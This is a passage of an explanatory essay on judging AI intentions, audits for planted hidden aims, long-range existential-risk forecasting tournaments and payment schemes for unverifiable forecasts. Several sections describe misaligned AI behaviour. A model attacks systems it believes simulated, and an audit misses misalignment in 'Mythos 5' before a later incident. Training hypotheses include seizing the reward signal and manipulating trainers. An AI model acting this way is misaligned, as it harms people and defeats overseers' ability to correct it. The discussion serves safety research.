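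Daniel Dennett argued that an agent has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. One of his examples is a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description is useful to an opponent, even though the program's code contains no line to that effect. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* similarly defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour in many contexts.

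Although Dennett's view seems to make intentions easier to establish, because enough behaviour would settle them, two explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well. For example, suppose a model attacks a system whenever the value of finishing its task exceeds the probability that the system is real multiplied by how bad it considers real harm.

| Reading | Probability that the system is real | Badness of real harm | Product |
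|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken but caring | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Informed but nearly indifferent | 100% | 10 | 10 |

Both versions attack if finishing is worth more than 10, and otherwise don't. A side bet on whether the system is real could reveal the probability the model assigns to that, but only if the model values the prize equally whether the system is real or simulated. If it values the prize less in a simulation, the bet again reveals only a product of probability and value. Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility.

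One could instead tell the model that the system is real and see whether it stops. If it does, it may have learned a fact, or it may have taken the statement as an order to stop. More tests would rule out one explanation in many such pairs. Dennett accepted that two explanations might still predict everything the agent would do equally well, and held that no deeper fact would then make one of them right. A realist would say that there is such a fact but that behaviour can't reveal it.

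It may also be unclear whether an intention belongs to the model or to a character it is playing. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. A pattern that predicts a model's behaviour under one prompt may belong to the character and disappear under the next prompt. On Dennett's view, the character could have intentions even if the underlying model had none that lasted from one conversation to another.

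In practice, investigators never have all of a model's behaviour, only a finite record and some replays, and the predictions that matter concern untested situations. Internal evidence is therefore useful on either view. It may reveal the intention itself to a realist, and it may help a follower of Dennett choose between patterns that agree so far but will differ later.

### Why a planted aim is easier to find

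The audits of planted aims could be checked against a known answer, but training records don't contain one for an aim that arose by itself, because nobody wrote it down. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that adding a behaviour through narrow extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a behaviour that emerged gradually may be more spread out. Their results show that the origin matters, since the same behaviours were easier to find when models learned them from invented reports than from example conversations.

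Someone also had to think of each planted aim and describe it in a sentence. An aim that emerged in training may have no one-sentence description. It might combine a wish to finish tasks, a habit of assuming that situations are simulated, and a weak concern for strangers, in proportions that vary with the prompt. An auditor could list all three and still be unable to predict what the model would do.

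Every model in the benchmark had a hidden aim, so the success rates don't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none. Suppose an audit detects 58 percent of hidden aims and wrongly reports one in 10 percent of models without them. If one model in a hundred has a hidden aim, about one report in 18 will be correct. The benchmark has an answer key that reveals false reports, but elsewhere a false report could stand for as long as nobody found a better explanation.

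Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 before its release did not reveal misalignment as severe as the later incident did. The company had never tested with a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation.

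## Consequences that lie generations away

People who decide how to develop or regulate a dangerous technology would like to know what it may do over the next century, but they have to decide long before anyone can check a forecast for 2100. The largest attempt to get careful forecasts that far ahead was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It asked participants how likely humanity was to suffer a catastrophe or go extinct by 2100.

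### The tournament

Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, the climate or existential risk in general. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe meant an event that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

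The participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and could revise their answers. Next, each group of superforecasters joined a group of experts for a second debate and another revision. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on this.

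The organisers promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. They also offered money for arguments that persuaded other participants. For questions about later dates, they needed another way to reward good work, so they chose to pay people for predicting one another's forecasts.

### Predicting other people's predictions

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed this kind of payment for questions that nobody can settle. In their version, the organiser divides forecasters into two teams, and each forecaster's prize shrinks as the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median grows.

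Suppose the five members of the other team put the chance of some disaster at 2, 4, 5, 9 and 30 percent. Their median is 5, so forecasts of 6, 8 and 15 percent have squared distances from it of 1, 9 and 100. The prize depends on this distance and is unaffected by whether the disaster happens.

The method relies on what forecasters expect of each other. If the other team consists of careful people with the same evidence, a forecaster's best guess at that team's median is the same as their best guess at the truth. In the paper's model, each forecaster receives a signal equal to the truth plus a random error, and working harder makes the error smaller. A forecaster whose signal is 15 percent expects both the truth and the average of everyone else's forecasts to be about 15 percent, and will therefore report 15 percent whether they care about the truth, the prize or both.

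The model assumes that errors are independent and average zero. If everyone's signal were 10 points too low, their reports would also be 10 points too low, and the prizes would not change.

Forecasters might also agree on an answer that took no work. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, nobody can gain by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

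Forecasters might also ignore evidence they think the other team lacks, such as an article in a little-known language. But if the other team has 50 people, each with an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent. The organiser can keep team membership secret to prevent friends on opposite teams from agreeing on their answers.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions that would settle within a month, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first competed for prizes for accuracy, the second competed under reciprocal scoring for closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery that ignored their forecasts. On the main measure, where lower is better, the groups' median scores were −0.53,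 −0.52 and −0.34, respectively. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as rewarding accuracy on this measure, but slightly worse on a second one that also scored how people judged their own uncertainty.

The result is encouraging, but the superforecasters in the experiment were competing for accuracy on questions that would soon be settled, so anyone trying to predict their answers had good reason to look for the truth. For questions about the year 2100, the people being predicted have only their own curiosity and reputation as reasons to look for it.

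The tournament also used the method differently. It asked participants for their own forecast and for a separate prediction of what others would say. It paid them for the second. A participant could therefore give any figure for the risk of extinction without losing money, as long as they knew what their colleagues thought.

### What the forecasters said

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

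| Event by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 10.25% | 4% |
| A natural pathogen does so | 8.14% | 3.62% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds during months of debate, even among the most active participants.

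Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. The same people also overestimated how worried others were. But someone who honestly thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

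There are also more ordinary explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, complained that the organisers spread the debate over 59 questions, even though a few points about AI accounted for most of the disagreement. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that about half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. If this skill indicates good judgement about the distant future, that is a reason to favour the lower estimates. However, the superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their advantage may simply have been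 familiarity.

Some answers were incoherent, and we can tell without waiting for 2100. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares two answers from a survey held after the tournament. The median expert gave a 16 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, but only a 10 percent chance that it would do so before 2100. Anything that happens before 2070 also happens before 2100, so the second figure should not be lower. If these were market prices, a trader could sell the first claim at 16 cents, buy the second at 10, and keep at least 6 cents whatever happened. The superforecasters made a smaller version of the same mistake, giving 3.75 and 3 percent.

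The way a question is asked can matter far more than this. In the institute's survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in …") rather than percentages. The effect on the tournament's participants was probably smaller, because most of them had thought about such risks before or were used to working with probabilities, but nobody has measured it.

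### The questions that have come due

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Test of AI | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
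|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. But they all reflect the same rapid progress, so the evidence in the experts' favour is much weaker than that. It is also evidence about how quickly AI improves, while the groups disagreed mainly about whether advanced AI would kill everyone. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 75 percent chance, and AI experts an 87 percent chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. But when the superforecasters assumed that it would exist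 by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38 to 1 percent.

Other forecasts about AI already look too low. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Hadshar notes in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that GPT-4 may have cost $50 million to train in August 2022, in which case the forecast was already too low when the tournament ended that October. After 2024, the superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050, as Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that some models then in training would cost closer to a billion dollars.

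The superforecasters also gave 2060 as the median date for a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The experts' median was 2046. The Olympiad gold medal of July 2025 came so much sooner than the superforecasters expected that 2060 is now hard to defend, although the medal doesn't settle the question, because a system that excels at mathematics need not be good at Atari games. The superforecasters' estimate of a 1 percent chance that Bostrom would recognise general intelligence by 2030 also looks much too low, and the AI experts' 9 percent probably does too.

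By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended current trends. The median of all forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending the trends.

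The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to identify whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any long-run risk. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the groups differed too little in accuracy for a correlation to show clearly. Many of the questions also concerned rare events that did not happen. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

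Even a clear correlation would not have been conclusive. Forecasting next year's test scores mostly requires a good sense of trends, and it is unclear whether people with that sense are also better at judging something unprecedented.

### Answers that come too late

At 3 percent interest, a prize of a dollar payable in 2100 was worth about ten cents in 2022, and most participants won't be alive to collect it. Even generous prizes wouldn't solve the more serious problem that feedback comes too late. A weather forecaster improves by seeing thousands of results, but the first result for 2100 will arrive after people have made the decisions the forecast was meant to inform. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes this as slow feedback in a field with extreme stakes.

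Logical induction's theorems allow any finite delay before a claim is settled, but they don't guarantee that a single forecast for 2100 will be accurate. By provability induction, an inductor learns to assign timely probabilities near 1 to the theorems in an endless sequence, however late their proofs arrive. This guarantee applies to the sequence as a whole and sets no date by which the probabilities must become accurate.

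If the deductive process also listed news reports, a report in 2101 that humanity had survived would eventually bring the price of "humanity will be extinct by 2100" down towards zero. But the logical induction criterion doesn't constrain the price on any fixed day, so a government that consulted the inductor in 2026 would have no guarantee about the price it saw.

The strongest of the results on average errors applies to a series of long-range forecasts only if each answer is available before the next prediction. Someone who forecasts a century ahead could meet this condition by making one forecast every hundred years, but would have only ten results after a thousand years, and the theorem would still guarantee nothing about the eleventh forecast.

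### Answers that can come from only one side

A market on human extinction has a further problem, even with a deadline of next week, because nobody would be left to collect if the answer were yes. A share that pays a dollar if humanity dies out is worthless to a buyer who wants to spend the dollar, whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent. Sellers would keep the buyers' money in every case where money was still of use, so the price would tend towards zero and would not reflect the risk.

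Someone who bets on human extinction cannot collect after winning, so such bets can pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, in return for $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here in 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. A pessimist who could borrow from a bank at a lower rate would do better to take that loan, because nobody would have to repay the bank after the end of the world either. The terms of such bets therefore depend on interest rates and on how far the optimist trusts the pessimist to repay, as well as on the risk of extinction.

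Survival provides very little evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose somebody in 2022 thought that the experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.4 percent for extinction by AI were equally likely to be right. If humanity is still here in 2100, the probability that the lower figure is right should rise from 50 percent to 50.7 percent. Extinction would favour the higher figure by 7.5 to 1, but hardly anyone would be alive to use that evidence. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the participants knew that survival would not show who had been right.

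A catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, is different because most people could survive it, so someone could score the forecasts whether or not one occurred. A single result would again be little evidence of whether 9 or 20 percent was the better estimate.

More evidence could come from events that would make extinction more or less likely. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and were likely to change their minds the most. They can learn from the answers only if they agree beforehand on how each question bears on the distant outcome, and they won't be able to check that link by observing the outcome.

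### Cluelessness

Even if humanity survived and kept perfect records forever, nobody could observe the total effect of an act, because that is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the act, and the records would cover only what happened. The consequences may also never end, and an act that has done more good than harm after 500 years may have done the reverse after 600.

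James Lenman argued in 2000 that this is a serious problem for consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. His main example is set in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC. A bandit spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Nobody at the time could have known this.

Ordinary acts can also have effects of this size. If you stop a stranger to ask for directions, you may delay when that person later conceives a child. A different sperm then fertilises the egg, and a different child is born. If everyone has two children, that child has about a thousand descendants in the tenth generation, none of whom would otherwise have existed, and each of them changes other people's lives. Lenman concluded that the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so they give a consequentialist hardly any reason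 to think one act is better than another.

An old reply is that effects fade like ripples on a pond. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, relied on this assumption in 1973. The assumption may hold for many effects, but it is implausible for those that determine who is born.

A better reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Helping an old woman across the road could lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so could leaving her on the kerb, and there is no reason to think one more likely than the other. Hilary Greaves defended this reply in 2016 for cases where the evidence is symmetrical. Helping then has the higher expected value because of its foreseeable benefit, but if the unforeseen effects are enormous, the chance that it will turn out for the best is still about one half.

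Lenman had objected that ignorance is not a good reason to assign equal probabilities. The cancellation has to be very exact when, for example, an act has a visible benefit of 1 and unseen effects of either plus or minus a million.

| Chance that the unseen effects are good | Expected unseen effect | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +1 |
| 50.0001% | +2 | +3 |
| 49.9999% | −2 | −1 |
| 60% | +200,000 | +200,001 |
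| 40% | −200,000 | −199,999 |

For the old woman and the road, 50 percent is easy to defend, because any distant effect we can imagine from one choice is just as easy to imagine from the other. Greaves thought the real difficulty lay in cases where the evidence is not symmetrical. For example, giving money for mosquito nets saves children from malaria, but it may also change the size of the population. That could strain resources or speed up economic growth, and each of these would have further effects. Greaves used the term "complex cluelessness" for cases like this, where there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects and nobody knows how to weigh them.

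One response is to settle on a probability anyway and act on it. A person who must choose in effect treats some figure as good enough. But if 40 percent and 60 percent are equally reasonable, the recommendation depends on an arbitrary choice between them.

Another response is to accept the whole range from 40 to 60 percent and reject an act only if some alternative is better at every point in the range. In the table, neither giving nor keeping the money is better at every point, so both are permissible. Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that this reasoning would leave an impartial donor free to choose a charity that grants the wishes of sick children over one that prevents malaria. Many people who donate to prevent malaria would find that hard to accept.

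Another response is to reject consequentialism. Lenman pointed out that under other moral views, people can have duties to keep promises and avoid cruelty without having to add up effects over centuries. This is less help to a charity or government whose purpose is to improve people's lives, which has to compare consequences whatever moral theory its staff hold.

Greaves and others have suggested looking for acts whose long-run effects are easier to predict. The usual example is preventing extinction, because extinction is permanent. This leaves fewer unknowns, but people still need to know how large the risk of extinction is and how much a given policy would lower it. The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of six on the size of the risk. Anyone who follows the advice also needs to believe that the lives of future people will be good on the whole.

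A logical inductor's deductive process would never list an answer to whether buying the nets did more good than keeping the money. It might list many related facts, such as how birth rates changed in the twenty years after a village received nets, and the inductor's probability for the original claim would have to be coherent with its probabilities for those facts. How much those facts should count towards the total good over all later centuries is another claim that no report will ever settle.

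## Proposals for paying or training without an answer

A charity may want to pay people for careful estimates of whether mosquito nets will do more good than harm over the coming centuries, even though it can never learn the answer. The simplest scheme asks two people the same question and pays them if they agree. Von Ahn and Dabbish applied the idea in a 2004 game, where two strangers saw the same picture and scored points when they typed the same label.

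*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes for paying people when nobody can check their answers, and points out that paying for agreement rewards people for saying what most others already know. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. Reciprocal scoring, which the extinction tournament used, reduces this problem by comparing each forecast with a whole team's median forecast. Newer proposals are attempts to find a better substitute for the missing answer.

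### Scoring a report against a later one

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes scoring forecasts against the report of someone who knows more. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, combines them with some private information and states a probability. After every report, the organiser closes the market with a small fixed probability, and the last report serves as the answer. The final few participants get a flat fee, and the organiser scores everyone else by how much they improved on the report before theirs.

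The score uses cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities matches another. If the previous report was p, a participant reports q, and the last report is r, the participant receives

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

multiplied by a sum of money that the organiser chooses in advance. In an ordinary prediction market, r would be 1 or 0, depending on what happened. The table shows the payments if that sum is $100, the previous report was 50 percent and the last report turns out to be 80 percent.

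| Report | Payment |
|---|---|
| 30% | −$34.14 |
| 70% | +$16.70 |
| 80% | +$19.27 |
| 95% | +$5.30 |

Participants therefore do best by reporting what they expect the last report to be. If everyone is honest, this expectation matches their own belief, because someone who expects a better informed successor to say 80 percent, on average, should already believe 80 percent.

The last participant reads the earlier reports and can be misled by them. In an example from the paper, the market stands at 50 percent, and the first participant has evidence that should move it to either 49 or 99 percent. The second and last participant knows almost nothing more. If the evidence points to 49 percent, the first participant earns about 2 cents on the scale above by reporting honestly. If the first participant falsely reports 99 percent instead, the second also reports about 99 percent, and the first earns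 about $64.

The lie works because the liar in effect determines the final report, which is used to score the lie. The result changes if the last participant has so much other evidence that the final report will be close to 100 percent if the answer is yes and close to zero if it is no. The honest report still earns about 2 cents on average, but the false one loses about $166, because the liar thinks there is a 51 percent chance that the answer is no.

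Srinivasan and colleagues calculate how many later reports are enough. By their formula, if each participant's evidence points to the right answer 70 percent of the time, then with 45 later reports no lie can be expected to shift the last report by more than one percentage point. The number rises to 149 if the evidence is right only 60 percent of the time. The last participants get a flat fee because too few reports follow theirs. To score about 100 people and leave out the last 45, the organiser would close the market with a probability of 1 in 145 after each report. Each participant then has a 27 percent chance of getting the flat fee, but can't know when reporting whether they will.

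### What honest reporting depends on

The proof that honesty pays assumes that participants reason perfectly, care only about their average payment, and know that the others do too. It also assumes that they would all hold the same probability if they had the same information. Different evidence must always lead to a different report, so that later participants can infer the evidence from the report. Everyone's evidence must have at least some minimum value, and nobody's can be overwhelming.

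The most demanding assumption is that the participants' pieces of evidence are independent, conditional on the true answer. This is roughly true if two engineers each test a different heater of the same model, but not if they both read the same test report, because an error in the report would mislead both.

Even when all the assumptions hold, honesty is only one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone. Another is for everyone to give the same number whatever their evidence. Nobody would then improve on the previous report, so every scored participant except the first would earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues regard this as a sufficient deterrent, since honest reporting pays more.

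Another equilibrium has no such penalty. If everybody reversed their reports, giving 30 percent when they believed 70 and 99 when they believed 1, every payment would be the same as if they were honest. The same symmetry left Contrast-Consistent Search unable to tell a probe that is always right from one that is always wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues think it is extremely unlikely that people would coordinate on reversed answers, which is reasonable for strangers who speak the same language. People would be more tempted to coordinate if the organiser scored each person against someone a fixed, even number of places later. They could then alternate between zero and 100 percent, so that each person contradicted the one before and matched the one they were scored against, and the formula would give them unlimited payments. Scoring everybody against the same final report prevents this.

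That report gives the last trader a lot of influence, and *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes this trader as "extremely powerful". According to the blog post *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), if 5 of 100 traders want to push the result in one direction, there is a 5 percent chance that one of them goes last. The post describes this as a clear improvement on markets that pay out at the closing price, where a rich manipulator might set the price at will. But it expresses doubt that the other traders will be honest if they are certain that their payment will never depend on the truth.

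*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a simpler version with play money. When trading ends, a random draw picks the winning side, and the final price of "yes" is the probability that "yes" wins. If that price is 80 cents, "yes" wins 80 percent of the time. The paper argues that participants could easily be led to share what they know in a chat and to trade as if the truth would settle the market. But the average payout equals the closing price, so someone who knows that the price is wrong, and expects it to stay wrong, can't profit from saying so.

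### What happened when people played

Srinivasan and colleagues ran no experiments and call for tests of their design. Lehmann reviews experiments on related schemes and concludes that nobody should yet rely on these schemes in science, policy or business.

The most discouraging result comes from a 2014 experiment by Gao and co-authors. In each of many rounds, players received one of two private signals and were asked to report it, and their payment depended on other players' reports. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than the truth. Players who received a fixed payment were more truthful. Lehmann notes that the experiment made cheating unusually easy and honesty effortless. In most real uses, people would have to do some research before they had anything honest to report.

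Baillon, Peker and van der Zee ran an experiment to test whether such payments make people work. Participants had to guess which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one, and could draw marbles from the true box by doing extra, unpaid tasks. People whose bets paid according to the right answer did the most extra tasks, those whose bets paid according to other people's choices did fewer, and those with a flat fee did the fewest. More draws led to better guesses. So payments based on other people's answers can get people to look for evidence, though less effectively than payments based on the truth.

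Two experiments tested markets that paid out based on their own prices. Ahlstrom-Vij had people trade on the share of black balls in an urn after seeing a few draws. A market that closed at a random time and paid the closing price was as accurate as one that paid according to the urn's actual contents. However, few participants passed a test on the rules, so they may not have noticed which market they were in. In an experiment with 78 people, Slamka and co-authors compared three such designs with an ordinary market. The three did slightly worse, but none of them beat chance on yes-or-no questions, so the participants may have had little knowledge for any market to aggregate.

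Psychologists once traded in a market on whether published findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers settled the market at its final prices, and no participant objected. Those prices turned out to be right for 75 percent of the studies. But the traders had expected real results to decide their payments, so their accuracy is no evidence that a market would work if traders knew results would never decide them.

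People's beliefs about a scheme can affect their answers more than its formula does. Many researchers have tested a method called the Bayesian truth serum by telling people that honest answers would earn them the most, without explaining why. In one such test, people making real donations gave 44 percent of their earnings. People asked only what they would give said 77 percent, compared with 47 percent among those who were also told that honesty paid best. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that it would work just as well if there were no formula behind the promise. The promise may also be false, since honesty pays best only if the other participants are honest too.

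### Paying for evidence

A price doesn't reveal the reasons behind it. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market where traders can submit evidence as well as probabilities, and where the evidence can settle the question. The main example is a market on which of several AI models is best at a task. In that market, a piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer, and each model passes or fails the question.

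The market closes when it has collected a set number of pieces of evidence. The organiser then draws the winner at random, giving a higher chance to options that more of the evidence supports. An option supported by a fraction θ of the pieces gets a weight of e^(θ/τ), where τ, the "temperature", controls how random the draw is.

The draw is random because traders also supply the evidence that decides the result. With a strict count, someone who had bet on model A might hide questions that A fails, and a few hidden questions could decide a close result. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on what a trader can achieve by hiding evidence. The table applies this limit to a market that closes after 100 questions, of which model A passes 80 and model B passes 50.

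| Temperature | Chance that A wins | Most that a trader with 5 questions can shift this chance by hiding some |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 25 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 65% | 5 points |
| 1 | 57% | 2.5 points |

Protecting against hidden evidence therefore makes the result less informative. At a temperature of 1, model A would win only 73 percent of the time even if it passed every question and B failed them all, so no well-informed trader would pay more than 73 cents for a share in A. Hossain and colleagues reply that the organiser can ignore the draw and count the evidence directly. The draw is then needed only to give traders a reason to reveal their evidence.

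Under a standard scoring rule, each trader receives a multiple of the logarithm of the probability they gave to the winning model, minus the same quantity for the previous trader. Here, though, the multiple shrinks as good evidence accumulates. Suppose it starts at $100, the market puts two models at 50 percent each, and a trader submits evidence that lowers the multiple to $90. The trader earns $6.93 whichever model wins, even without changing the probabilities. If the market already stood at 90 to 10, the same evidence would earn only $3.25 on average, because there was less uncertainty to resolve. With two models and a starting multiple of $100, the organiser can't lose more than about $69.

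If an outside event settles the market, traders do best by reporting their true beliefs and all their evidence. If the evidence settles it, they can gain by withholding evidence, but the organiser can make this gain as small as desired by raising the temperature. The proofs assume that finding evidence costs nothing and that traders can hide evidence but not forge it. Hossain and colleagues report no experiments.

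### Who judges the evidence

Somebody has to reject evidence that is forged, wrong, irrelevant or a copy of an earlier piece. Hossain and colleagues considered paying traders to check each other's evidence, but a trader who had bet on model A would want to approve only evidence that favours A. The researchers instead use a language model, which accepts or rejects each piece and gives reasons. Anyone who disagrees has a limited time to challenge the decision.

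Would-be challengers bid for this right in an auction by offering to put money at risk. The winner writes a counter-argument, and the same language model decides again. If the model reverses its decision, the challenger gets the money back with a small reward, and otherwise loses it. Hossain and colleagues admit that the model, as judge, remains a central point of failure, but they expect better models to make fewer errors.

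When a question has several options, useful evidence distinguishes between them. One suggested measure of a test question's quality is the number of models that fail it divided by the number that pass. With four models, a question that only one passes scores 3, while a question that all or none pass scores zero.

For questions that an outside event will settle, Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring a piece of evidence by how much it changes the judge's own probabilities. The measure adds up all changes regardless of direction, a drawback they don't discuss. A misleading argument that moved the judge from 50 to 90 percent would count as good evidence, and so would the rebuttal that moved it back to 50. The organiser would pay for both, although the outside event would still settle the bets correctly.

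### A trainer who can correct any claim

In 2024, Abram Demski, who proved the Sawin–Demski theorem with Will Sawin, proposed a way of training AI systems that lets the trainer influence the probability of any claim. In logical induction, the deductive process gives feedback only on the sentences it lists. All other claims are latent, meaning they never receive feedback themselves. Demski suggested that a trainer should be able to add any trader to the market. If a system gives a 97 percent probability that a heater is safe and the trainer disagrees, the trainer can add a trader who sells shares in that claim.

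Demski calls this complete feedback. It extends to the other traders, because a new trader can calculate what an existing one is about to buy, then sell the same amount. A designer could also let the trainer change each trader's wealth directly.

Most AI training gives partial feedback. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a system receives a reward for what it does but no direct feedback on why. Demski argues that partial feedback can never rule out some harmful hypotheses. One is that the goal is to obtain the reward by any means, including taking control of the reward signal or manipulating the people who give it. This hypothesis correctly predicts every reward the trainer gives, so no pattern of rewards counts against it. Another is the human simulator, which tells people what they would conclude for themselves. With complete feedback, a trainer could say directly that "whatever earns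 a reward is good" is false.

The system would also have to decide which feedback to trust. Suppose it expects the trainer to say soon that standing still is best. If it trusts that future correction, it will stop moving immediately. A trainer who didn't want this could say "stand still from now until I tell you otherwise". Demski wants the system to ignore feedback that it could get only by manipulating people, so that it has nothing to gain from manipulating them. But a trader that starts with enough money might still buy shares that lead the system to influence its trainer, who then rewards that trader. Demski leaves it to the trainer to notice and penalise such traders. He claims that complete feedback is necessary for safety, but not that it is sufficient.

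Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that logical induction concerns beliefs, while the willingness to accept correction concerns desires. He thought that being able to make an AI believe the sky is green was an odd example of control. Demski replied that beliefs can affect the world, as actions do, whenever someone acts on them. A user can also turn a question-answering system into something like an agent by asking it which steps would achieve a goal.

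Byrnes's more serious objection is that if a system is continually trained to predict accurately, and a trainer forces it to believe something false, further training may bypass the correction, for example by storing the same knowledge in another form. Byrnes saw no such danger where more than one prediction would be accurate. If a system acts on its own predictions, "I will stand up" and "I will stay seated" each come true if predicted, so a trainer can choose between them without working against the training. Demski agreed that something has to make that choice.

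Byrnes also questioned whether harmful hypotheses must remain under partial feedback. A designer could restrict the part of the system that forms beliefs to a simple kind of model that can't contain a scheming agent. Demski assumes a space of hypotheses rich enough to include one, which is plausible for a large neural network but need not be true of every design. Even if the feedback can't exclude a hypothesis, training may not select it.

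### Judges with money

In 2025 Demski extended the idea by treating the deductive process as a trader with unlimited money that buys every share in a proved sentence for a dollar. Anyone holding a share can sell it to this trader, which has the same effect as a payout when a claim is settled. People outside the market give the trader unlimited money because they trust it, but nothing inside the market marks it as the source of truth.

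Other judges can then be weaker. They may push a price towards some middle value instead of a dollar or zero, and they may have only a limited amount to spend. Demski's main example is a trader who favours simple sentences, buying more of those with shorter descriptions. Some of these sentences will later be proved, which earns the trader a profit. Others can be neither proved nor refuted, so no proof will ever correct the price that the trader's purchases help to set.

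The Occam bound keeps the limit prices of simple independent sentences away from zero and one, but so loosely that two logical inductors can disagree completely about whether Peano arithmetic is consistent. A judge with unlimited money could remove this freedom by always buying "Peano arithmetic is consistent" below 95 cents and selling it above, which would hold the price at 95 cents. Nobody could exploit that price by trading the sentence alone, because no theorem would ever rule out the worlds in which they lose.

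However, judges must not contradict each other. Suppose a second judge held "ZFC is consistent" at 97 cents, although that claim can't be worth more than "Peano arithmetic is consistent". A trader could sell the first claim at 97 and buy the second at 95, gaining at least 2 cents a day for ever.

Demski points out a similar conflict with proof. A judge with unlimited money might insist that some simple sentence is worth at least 5 cents. If the deductive process refuted that sentence, it would sell shares for nothing, and anyone could buy them and sell them to the other judge at 5 cents without limit.

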